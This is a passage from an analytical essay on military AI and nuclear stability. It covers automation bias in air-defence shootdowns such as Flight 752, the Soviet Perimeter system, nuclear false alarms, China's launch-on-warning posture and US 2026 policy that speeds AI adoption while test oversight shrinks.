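| About 02:00 | Iran attacks the bases in Iraq |
| 04:54 | The Tor unit moves, according to Iran |
| 05:00–05:39 | Four other airliners leave the same airport |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it |
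| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it, according to Iran |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

Nobody had realigned the air defence unit with north after it moved. The Iranian Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) put the error at 107 degrees, which Iran's final report changed to 105. The airliner was southeast of the unit and flying northwest, but on the operator's display it appeared to be heading for Tehran from the southwest, as an American cruise missile might.

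The operator tried to contact his coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. He waited 20 seconds and fired without permission. Iran's investigators say the aircraft would have been saved if any one of four failures had not occurred: the misalignment, the lost message, the misidentification and the unauthorized launch. The combination resembles what Perrow called a normal accident. Janes (2020) points out that the centre had recently cleared the flight to leave, so it might have noticed the alignment error if it had received the message.

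On this account, the computer's only error was displaying wrong directions, because a person had given it a false north. The operator misidentified the airliner and fired, but his commanders had created the conditions for both errors. They had put the unit on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open. Canada's investigators think the commanders had probably also delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual, though not to the operator.

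Iran's military had already rated the risk of misidentifying flights from that airport as low. It planned to halt commercial flights if an air attack began, according to passages from Iran's final report in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021). That plan did little to protect flights from Iran's own nervous crews before any attack. The American aviation regulator, however, banned American airlines from the area two and a half hours before Flight 752 left, citing the potential for "miscalculation or misidentification".

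The four airliners that left after 04:54 should have given Iran a chance to find the fault, since each would also have appeared in the wrong place. Iran says the unit was on standby until about five minutes before Flight 752 took off. Canada's investigators doubt this, because a unit on high alert would normally start working at once. They had access to classified intelligence but not to the crash site or the operator, so neither account is certain.

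Iran showed little public sign of learning from the disaster. Officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and bulldozers cleared the site before foreign investigators could examine it. The military then reassessed the risk, taking into account the errors that had occurred, and still concluded that the flight had been safe to depart. Iran had lost 290 people to the same kind of mistake in 1988, but suffering that loss evidently didn't teach its military how to avoid making the mistake itself.

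### Why none of these mistakes started a war

The victims' identities probably did more to prevent escalation than anything the crews did. In 1988, Iran was exhausted after nearly eight years of war with Iraq and had little hope of beating the US Navy. It complained to the United Nations and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. In 2003, the dead were American and British, and neither government would attack its own side.

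A third Patriot incident shows that a machine's error can provoke an attack even from its own side. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and bombed a radar. Because both sides belonged to the same coalition, they could establish what had happened and stop, which might be much harder for a Chinese and an American crew.

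Most of the people on Flight 752 were travelling on Iranian passports. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, demanded reparations but didn't threaten force. The greater danger that night was that Iran's leaders would make the same mistake as the operator. An Iranian general later said that the air-defence network had warned of incoming cruise missiles several times, although no American attack came. If senior commanders had acted on those warnings, they might have fired more missiles at American bases.

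These cases suggest that the chance of a forceful response, *q* in the earlier formula, depends heavily on whom the missile hits, which has little to do with how careful the crew was. They can't show how high *q* would be between two nuclear powers.

### Trusting too much, then too little

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that users' trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. In the first, people overestimate how well it works, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence. In the second, the trust gap, the technology has improved but people trust it too little, perhaps because of early accidents. His example is the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones. In the third, calibration, people's expectations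 match what the technology can do.

Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for relations between nuclear powers. Too much distrust can also be harmful, for example if an officer ignores an algorithm that has correctly recognized a false alarm. But he suggests a little distrust may be useful in missile warning, where believing a false alarm could be catastrophic.

Horowitz presents the stages as a simplified model, and some technologies skip the early hype. The air-defence cases do not fit the order well. He gives the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as an example of automation bias, but Patriot had been in service for nearly two decades by then. Aegis was much newer in 1988, and the *Vincennes* crew did not err by trusting the computer too readily.

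One reason may be that experience with a reliable machine can create too much trust. An operator who has never seen a machine fail has little reason to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Horowitz mentions an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid.

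A crew can also trust a system the right amount for one task and too much for another. Patriot operators' trust in the system may have been appropriate when ballistic missiles were the only likely targets, but it was too high when thousands of friendly aircraft were overhead.

### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects people's willingness to take its advice. Roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten test rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and the time to answer was seven or ten seconds.

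In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and whether its advice was right.

People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

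The curve is suggestive, but it doesn't measure automation bias directly, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, hardly better than chance, and someone who is nearly guessing may be sensible to follow a well-tested adviser. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so very few were real experts. The study also compared different people at one time, so it can't show that teaching a moderately informed person more would make them more careful.

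Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
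| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow wrong advice. The last row probably overstates how often both groups rejected good advice. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was already right and kept their answer would count as rejecting the advice.

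The study also doesn't show why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but once the researchers accounted for other differences, AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military training may have helped. The cadets also volunteered through a course that gave them a small bonus for taking part, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public.

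### New machines and untested crews

An experienced incumbent may have to learn again when to trust a new kind of system. The AI software that helped American forces choose targets in Iran in 2026 can fail in ways that officers don't learn to recognize from years of working with radars. Officers who have used AI casually may also fall in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people were most willing to take AI's advice.

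A good early record would be weak evidence that a system is safe. If a new system made no mistakes in its first 1,000 uses, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule. Over 41,000 flights like those in 2003, that rate would mean about 120 mistakes. A crew could easily come to trust the system long before there was enough evidence to justify that trust.

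The incumbent's instructors, records and frequent exercises should help it find faults sooner. In the Patriot case, exercises did reveal the identification problem before the war, but nobody with enough authority insisted on fixing it.

If a challenger's forces have seen little combat, their crews may never have had to pick out an attack among airliners, friendly aircraft and false alarms while expecting to die if they hesitate. Flight 752 suggests how badly a first real alert can go, although Iran is a much weaker state than China or Russia and one disaster can't establish a pattern. The survey suggests that crews who know almost nothing about AI may be slightly less willing to follow it than people who know a little. They would then avoid some of its errors but also ignore some correct warnings.

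Crews may not need combat experience to avoid these errors. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians of their age, even though they had not yet served as officers. A challenger could give its crews thousands of realistic practice decisions and tell them immediately which ones were wrong, which is often better feedback than real wars provide.

The cadets also took better account of how much testing their adviser had undergone. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they heard that the adviser had finished extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. This habit is useful if the description is true, but if an incumbent or a challenger cuts tests short to keep up with a rival and tells its crews that the system is ready, the crews who pay most attention to testing may be misled most.

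## Who automates nuclear warning and launch

If leaders with nuclear weapons believe a false alarm, they could start a war that kills millions, far more than the planeload of people an air-defence crew can kill by the same mistake. They may also have only minutes to decide. Horowitz predicts that states unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will accept riskier automation. Soviet and Russian behaviour partly supports this, but the United States took similar risks when it was far stronger than its rival, and China kept its weapons at low alert when they were most vulnerable.

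### The Dead Hand

Soviet planners worried that a surprise attack on Moscow would kill everyone who could order retaliation, so they developed Perimeter, a system of reserve command posts and radio-carrying rockets.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the Perimeter system fitted into the Soviet launch procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, leaders could send a preliminary command, which switched on the launch communications without firing anything. The command also allowed a reserve post to order a launch, but only if the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the country's leaders and the General Staff's main command post. Perimeter's rockets would then broadcast the order directly to missile silos.

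Experts disagree about whether a person in the reserve post still had to make the launch decision. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records conflicting accounts from two insiders. In December 1992, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that the country had a fully automatic system called the Dead Hand. He said that sensors detecting light, radioactivity and a jump in air pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. He also said that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

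Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the sensor trigger, told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union never built it. Two senior officials had approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, whom Surikov identified as Korobushin.

A 1985 document supports Surikov. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for military industry, complained in it that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if the system already existed. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) concludes from this that the automatic version was never more than an idea, and that Perimeter only sends orders.

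Drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, Blair (1993) wrote that the "doomsday machine" existed and that Russia kept it ready for combat. The accounts are easier to reconcile if his sources were describing the rockets and bunkers, which were real, and not an automatic trigger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that in most accounts Perimeter passed launch authority to local commanders. A person would probably have made the final decision, but outsiders still don't know how free that person was to refuse.

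Fear inspired the project. Korobushin said he had firmly believed until the mid-1980s that the United States was willing and able to strike first. In a 1981 speech published in the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack. Party officials in Moscow worked night shifts so that somebody was always on duty. Horowitz's theory predicts that a government this frightened would find automation tempting, and Soviet engineers did design an automatic trigger. But the country's top military officer rejected it, probably at the height of the fear or soon after.

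Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Zheleznyakov, a Russian source in a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said its point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is real. But RAND analysts count a false indication of attack from Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, as one of three ways an unintended nuclear war could start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Perimeter cut the chance of leaders launching on a false alarm in a crisis from 2% to 0.5%, but had a 0.1% chance of triggering a launch by mistake. The total risk of a mistaken launch would fall from 2% to about 0.6%. If the chance of a mistaken trigger were 2% instead, the total would rise to about 2.5%.

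### An uncrewed torpedo and a crewed bomber

Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone once known as Status-6, is Russia's clearest step towards an uncrewed nuclear weapon. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor for the first time.

*Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class designed to carry Poseidon, left port for sea trials on August 17, 2026. The navy had expected to have it in service by 2020 (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). Tests of Poseidon were still under way in late October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌*). The site also reports that the navy could receive the submarine within a year or two, and that experts expect the first Poseidons to begin combat duty before 2030.

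People would still decide when to use Poseidon, which a Russian expert quoted by 凤凰网 describes as waiting in the ocean until it receives a signal. Its reported range is 10,000 kilometres and its reported top speed is 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, so its longest journey would take more than three days. A bomber crew could turn around if leaders discovered a mistake during the journey. The extra danger with Poseidon is that leaders might have no reliable way to call it back, because radio barely works underwater.

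The United States has kept people aboard its new nuclear bomber, the B-21. In 2016, during its development, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles said, "I like the man in the loop." This fits the prediction, since a country with many well-hidden missile submarines gains little from an uncrewed bomber that can stay airborne for weeks.

But Russia also has missile submarines and mobile missiles, and Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes estimates of about 4,300 Russian warheads and 3,700 American ones. Russia seems mainly worried that American defences will stop its missiles, not that it will have none left to fire. Horowitz himself attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons mostly to its weaker conventional forces. Poseidon is therefore better evidence that states take risks to offset a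 rival's strengths than that they do so because their arsenals are vulnerable.

### Risks the stronger side took

In the late 1950s, the United States had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower nevertheless gave certain senior commanders advance permission to use them if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president. His administration completed the instructions in 1959, and his successors kept versions of them. Advance delegation, like an automatic trigger, protects a country's ability to retaliate by removing its leader from the decision. A commander still decides, but may know very little about what is happening elsewhere.

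In January 1968, one of the B-52s assigned to fly over the Thule radar crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. According to Sagan, nobody had imagined this kind of accident. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium across the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The Soviet Union had far fewer weapons and was more careful with them. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons. Early Soviet ballistic missiles were on duty without their warheads, which a separate organization kept in storage. Soviet planners assumed that a crisis would give them time to get ready.

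The United States probably felt insecure too, because Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach its bomber bases. That explains Eisenhower's decision, and a defender of the prediction could cite it. But if every state that takes a risk counts as insecure, no evidence could ever contradict the prediction. Testing it requires a measure of insecurity that doesn't depend on how a state behaves. By the simplest such measure, the number of weapons likely to survive an attack, the Soviet Union of 1959 was much less secure than the United States, yet it took fewer risks with its bombers and warheads.

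The incumbent also built some of the technology first. The United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders in the 1960s, well before Perimeter.

### When the warning was wrong

False alarms occurred on both sides, and the causes were sometimes strikingly similar.

| Date | Country | Cause | How people found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | Soviet Union | An officer ran training data to impress a visiting official | The warning army's command centre called off the alarm |
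| November 1979 | United States | A training scenario got into the live warning system | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| June 1980 | United States | A computer chip costing 46 cents failed | The number of missiles on the screens kept changing, and sensors showed none |
| September 1983 | Soviet Union | Software misread a satellite signal in difficult light | The satellite's picture showed no launch |

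In 1979, a training tape caused a false alarm, and American fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. A training tape had also caused a 1962 false alarm about a missile heading for Florida. In 1980, a faulty chip caused a false alarm that led bomber crews to start their engines, and it caused another three days later. In 1978, a Soviet false alarm of a missile attack from China reached the General Staff and ended about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

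The most famous alarm came on the night of September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system called Oko reported several missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the system.

Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm probably reached the General Staff automatically, before Petrov's assessment, and officers there were used to false alarms. At most, they would probably have asked leaders for the preliminary command, which would not have launched anything. Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating.

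Korobushin's testimony casts some doubt on that last point. He said his main aim was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. Surikov went further, saying that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could absorb an attack and respond, so they preferred to strike first. If these men were right, Soviet leaders were under more pressure to act quickly than Podvig believes. But even Korobushin said the missile forces didn't treat an attack as confirmed until radar had picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first would land. In 1983, the radars would have detected no missiles.

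These cases show that the danger depends on what happens after an alarm as well as on how often alarms occur. A state that waits for confirmation from a separate set of sensors can survive a bad warning system. We can't tell from these cases which country had more false alarms, because the Soviet records are full of gaps.

It also helped that Petrov doubted Oko, partly because it was new and unreliable. An officer working with an AI system that had been right for ten years might find its warnings much harder to dismiss. However, AI that recognized launches sooner could give leaders more time to check, unless the military shortened its own procedures in response.

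### China's move towards launch on warning

China fits the prediction least well. For decades after its first nuclear test in 1964, it had a small arsenal that an American or Soviet attack might have destroyed. Yet it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and generally stored its warheads apart from its missiles. It is moving to higher alert only now, when it has far more weapons.

The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published on December 23, 2025, says that China "probably made progress" in 2024 on what it calls early warning counterstrike. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* explains that this is similar to launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode.

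The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which can fire quickly. According to Erickson (2025), China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. In December 2024, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as a counterstrike would require. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising this for the rest of the decade.

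A land-based American missile would take roughly half an hour to reach China, so an alert after four minutes would leave about 26 minutes to check the warning, decide and launch. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave much less time.

These estimates come from a rival government. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon's 2025 report focuses on new information rather than repeating older assessments, so an omission doesn't mean the Pentagon has changed its mind. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging how fast China's arsenal is growing. When reporters asked about the silos, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman didn't address the details and accused the United States of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own forces,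 according to The Edge Singapore.

Cost partly explains the timing. Launch on warning requires expensive satellites and fast-firing missiles, which China lacked in 1980, so it couldn't have adopted the policy even if it had wanted to. But cost doesn't explain why China also avoided risks that required little money, such as keeping warheads on its missiles or giving commanders advance permission to fire. Chinese leaders seem to have cared more about control, and to have thought that even a small chance of retaliation would deter a rival.

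A larger arsenal can also make leaders either less or more tempted to launch early. To use invented numbers, if China had 20 missiles in silos and expected 10% to survive an attack, it would have two left if it waited until after the attack to launch. With 300 missiles and the same survival rate, it would have 30 left, a much more secure second strike, but it would lose 270. Growth should therefore make leaders calmer if they want only enough weapons to retaliate, but it will make launching early more tempting if they want to keep most of their weapons.

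The Pentagon said that China had slightly more than 600 warheads at the end of 2024 and was on course for over 1,000 by 2030. If Horowitz is right that vulnerability explains China's interest in quick launches, that interest should fall as its arsenal grows. Vulnerability will look like a poor explanation if China keeps practising quick launches once it has 1,000 warheads and more missile submarines at sea.

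Launch on warning is different from letting AI decide whether to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

### Promises of human control

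The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. America's defence law for 2025 also calls for this. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reported in June 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made such an explicit commitment.

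Russia isn't party to any of these statements. Its published doctrine doesn't mention AI, but it reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which implies human control. A president could still satisfy that rule by switching on an automatic system in a crisis, as Belyakov proposed in 1985. Under the doctrine, reliable data about an incoming missile attack has also been a possible justification for nuclear use since 2020, and in 2024 Russia widened this to cover mass launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep opponents guessing, and that the Soviet preference for waiting survives.

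AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither would ever have considered giving it up. Political leaders trust their own judgement, and authoritarian ones are especially reluctant to share power. Akhromeev's rejection of the Dead Hand is consistent with this. But serious Soviet officials proposed an automatic system, and two of them approved a design, so the agreement rules out something a state might actually do.

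The weakness of China's agreement with Biden is that it mainly covers the last step, the launch itself. China could comply fully and still launch on a false warning from an AI system, because a president who has ten minutes to respond to that warning is still in control of the launch. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 was more demanding. It required a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

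### How one side's sensors become the other side's risk

An incumbent can increase nuclear danger without automating anything in its own nuclear forces. A weaker rival that fears American AI can find its mobile launchers and submarines may put its missiles on higher alert, give commanders advance permission to fire, or automate part of its warning system. The incumbent's adoption of AI would have created much of the pressure to take these steps, even though the challenger would look reckless for taking them.

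This depends on whether AI can find the weapons well enough, which Horowitz doubts. Launchers keep moving, and the attacker would need to find nearly all of them at once while the defender tried to hide them.

Larger arsenals are harder to destroy completely. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each launcher has a 60% chance of destroying all of a force of ten, but only a 0.6% chance of destroying all of a force of 100. According to a document that Podvig cites, the Soviet military expected to lose about 85% of its mobile launchers in an attack but still thought the rest could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia today probably has little to fear from moderately good tracking, while North Korea has much more to fear.

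Submarines are even harder to track. An enemy could place sensors in narrow waters that submarines have to pass through, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But even watching Chinese and British submarines, which have to use known routes, would take an enormous number of sensors. Small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily send back what they find. Better software won't solve these problems without better batteries and communications.

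The 2026 war with Iran gives some reason to take the threat to land-based launchers more seriously. American drones circled overhead and tried to destroy hidden missiles before Iranian crews could fire them. According to AI Frontiers, this contest went on for months, and Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles during it. The war therefore shows that AI-assisted hunting can be fast, but doesn't show that it can disarm a country in a single strike. American drones would also have much more trouble staying in the air over China or Russia.

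The counterargument is convincing about what an attacker could do now, but it may not reassure the state that owns the missiles. A government buying launchers today expects to use them for decades, so it has to guess how good American sensors will become in that time. It can't inspect the software, and AI has often improved faster than experts expected. Even a mistaken fear can lead a state to adopt a dangerous alert posture.

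The pressure can also come from systems not used to hunt nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks. If a rival used AI to carry out a cyberattack on these satellites in a conventional war, the United States might think its nuclear forces were the target. The pressure would then come from the challenger, and the incumbent might overreact.

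Rivals may also misread each other because they think about deterrence differently. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russian strategy relies more on ambiguity, coercive signals and early escalation than Western strategy does. An American AI system trained on Western assumptions might classify a Russian warning as preparation for an attack, even if the software worked as designed. Her argument is conceptual, and she doesn't claim that Russia has put AI into its nuclear decisions.

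### Two proposed agreements

Horowitz suggests that nuclear-armed states could agree to keep a human in control of every launch decision while still being allowed to use AI for tasks such as recognizing missile launches. This would rule out a true Dead Hand. He recognizes that the states most afraid of a sudden attack would be the least willing to sign, and those states are the most dangerous according to his theory. An agreement between only the United States and China might still be useful if it made their existing promise more specific.

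His other proposal is an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Countries would notify each other about some of their autonomous systems and share information after accidents. This wouldn't prevent accidents, but it could make a violent response to them less likely. Horowitz thinks the naval agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and software is harder to monitor than ships, because nobody can see from outside how much of a drone's behaviour is autonomous. A state that explained why its system had failed might also help a rival build a better one.

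## How the United States is adopting military AI

The United States publishes far more about its military AI than China or Russia does, including complaints from its own auditors, so outsiders can compare what American leaders say about risk with what their forces do. In 2026, those leaders openly chose to accept more risk to move faster. AI has greatly sped up the choice of targets in war, but many other plans are running late, and the military hasn't published figures on how often its AI makes mistakes.

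### A lead described as a race

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the US policy on military AI in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memo dated January 9. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) He wants the military to build on its lead over its adversaries, but he calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". He tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

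Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what its designers and users intend. In his memo, Hegseth doesn't define the term or say how badly aligned a system would have to be for waiting to be better. He weighs delay against poor alignment in the same way for software that drafts letters and software that helps plan strikes, although a mistake in a strike plan could be far worse. The memo is consistent with the idea that incumbents gamble because they fear losing their lead, but someone who simply thought AI would win wars could also have written it.

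Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and to report every month on how quickly the most important ones reach users. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The memo doesn't require a count of errors or accidents, though its classified annexes might. A manager can therefore win funding by raising *N* in the earlier formula, even if nobody measures *p*.

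On June 5, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which extends the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

NSPM-11 does address safety, through assurance, one of its four "pillars." According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to the government, this means AI should be reliable and controllable, with rigorous testing throughout. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the memorandum doesn't name an office to do this work or direct any money to it.

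### Thirty days to field a new model

Hegseth wants the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. NSPM-11 also sets a deadline of about a month.

A reasonable argument for the rule is that newer models are often more reliable, so a military that uses a year-old model may make mistakes that a newer model would avoid. But companies release new models every few months, so a military that followed the rule would spend much of its time in the risky break-in period that Geist and Lohn describe.

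Some tests fit into 30 days much more easily than others. To be reasonably sure that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A computer can run these in an afternoon if it can mark the answers itself. But testing whether operators notice the model's mistakes requires real teams. If each trial took two hours, ten teams working eight hours a day would need 75 days to complete 3,000 trials. A short deadline therefore makes testers more likely to skip the tests that would reveal automation bias. The Pentagon could gain time by testing models before their public release, if the companies agreed.

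Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on AI companies' own assessments because it can't evaluate the models independently on the scale it needs. They also distinguish two checks that might be confused in the push for speed. Security accreditation, which often takes 12 to 18 months, tests whether software would endanger the network it runs on. Capability evaluation tests whether the software does what the seller claims and how it fails. They would let the military use a model with provisional security approval, but never without a capability evaluation.

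Pentagon testing policy had weaknesses before the new deadline. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Pentagon's policies with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The policies for buying software included some of these practices, but those for major weapons and for the Pentagon's main fast track, which together account for most of its weapons spending, largely did not.

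### Who can waive the rules

Hegseth's memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when these slow down experiments and fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth also tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

The under secretary for research and engineering set up the board and receives the monthly reports on how fast the priority projects are moving. Since August 2025, the same under secretary has overseen the Chief Digital and AI Office, which both promotes AI and supervises its responsible use. The memo doesn't require anyone outside the chain of people responsible for speed to approve the removal of a rule. This is almost the reverse of SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme, where independent engineers must approve any waiver. The board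 may use its power sensibly, and many of the rules it can remove probably have nothing to do with safety.

The public debate over moving the AI office was mostly about whether the move would slow AI adoption. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion" and quotes the first director of the office's predecessor, who thought the armed forces would take it to mean that AI wasn't a priority. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the change had let the office move "much more quickly".

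The board can't waive the operational and live-fire tests that Congress requires by law, but the armed services may be able to avoid some of them by using the fast track, called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff at the Pentagon's independent testing office told auditors that this worried them, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

### Fewer people to check

That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. It later regained some posts. GAO's figures allow a rough estimate of the workload:

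| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per post | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The office has about 30% more programmes per post, even though it dropped 92 programmes from its list. If it had kept them all, it would have nearly six per post. Staff said they were overseeing weapons outside their expertise.

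The Defense News article *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts. It reports that the office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and that only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes.

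These figures cover all kinds of weapons, not just those with AI. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The military services can still test programmes that the independent office doesn't oversee. GAO found a greater chance that faulty weapons will reach troops, but no confirmed case of this happening.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, examines the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI and speed up its adoption through rigorous assessment and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the AI office was restructuring. At about the same time,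 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was higher.

GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the military about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in service, and three didn't know whether anyone would. Four had not identified the operational risks. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the Marine Corps couldn't use the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools on classified networks and the Air Force had trouble seeing how companies' proprietary models worked. Ten systems are too few to represent the whole military.

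Some of this neglect began before Hegseth's strategy. The council that coordinates responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, under President Biden, and didn't meet again until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, so it doesn't measure the effects of the 2026 strategy. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

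An incumbent's experience should help it avoid repeating mistakes, but only if it records them. In April 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* urged federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from the AI they had already bought.

### Human judgement over the use of force

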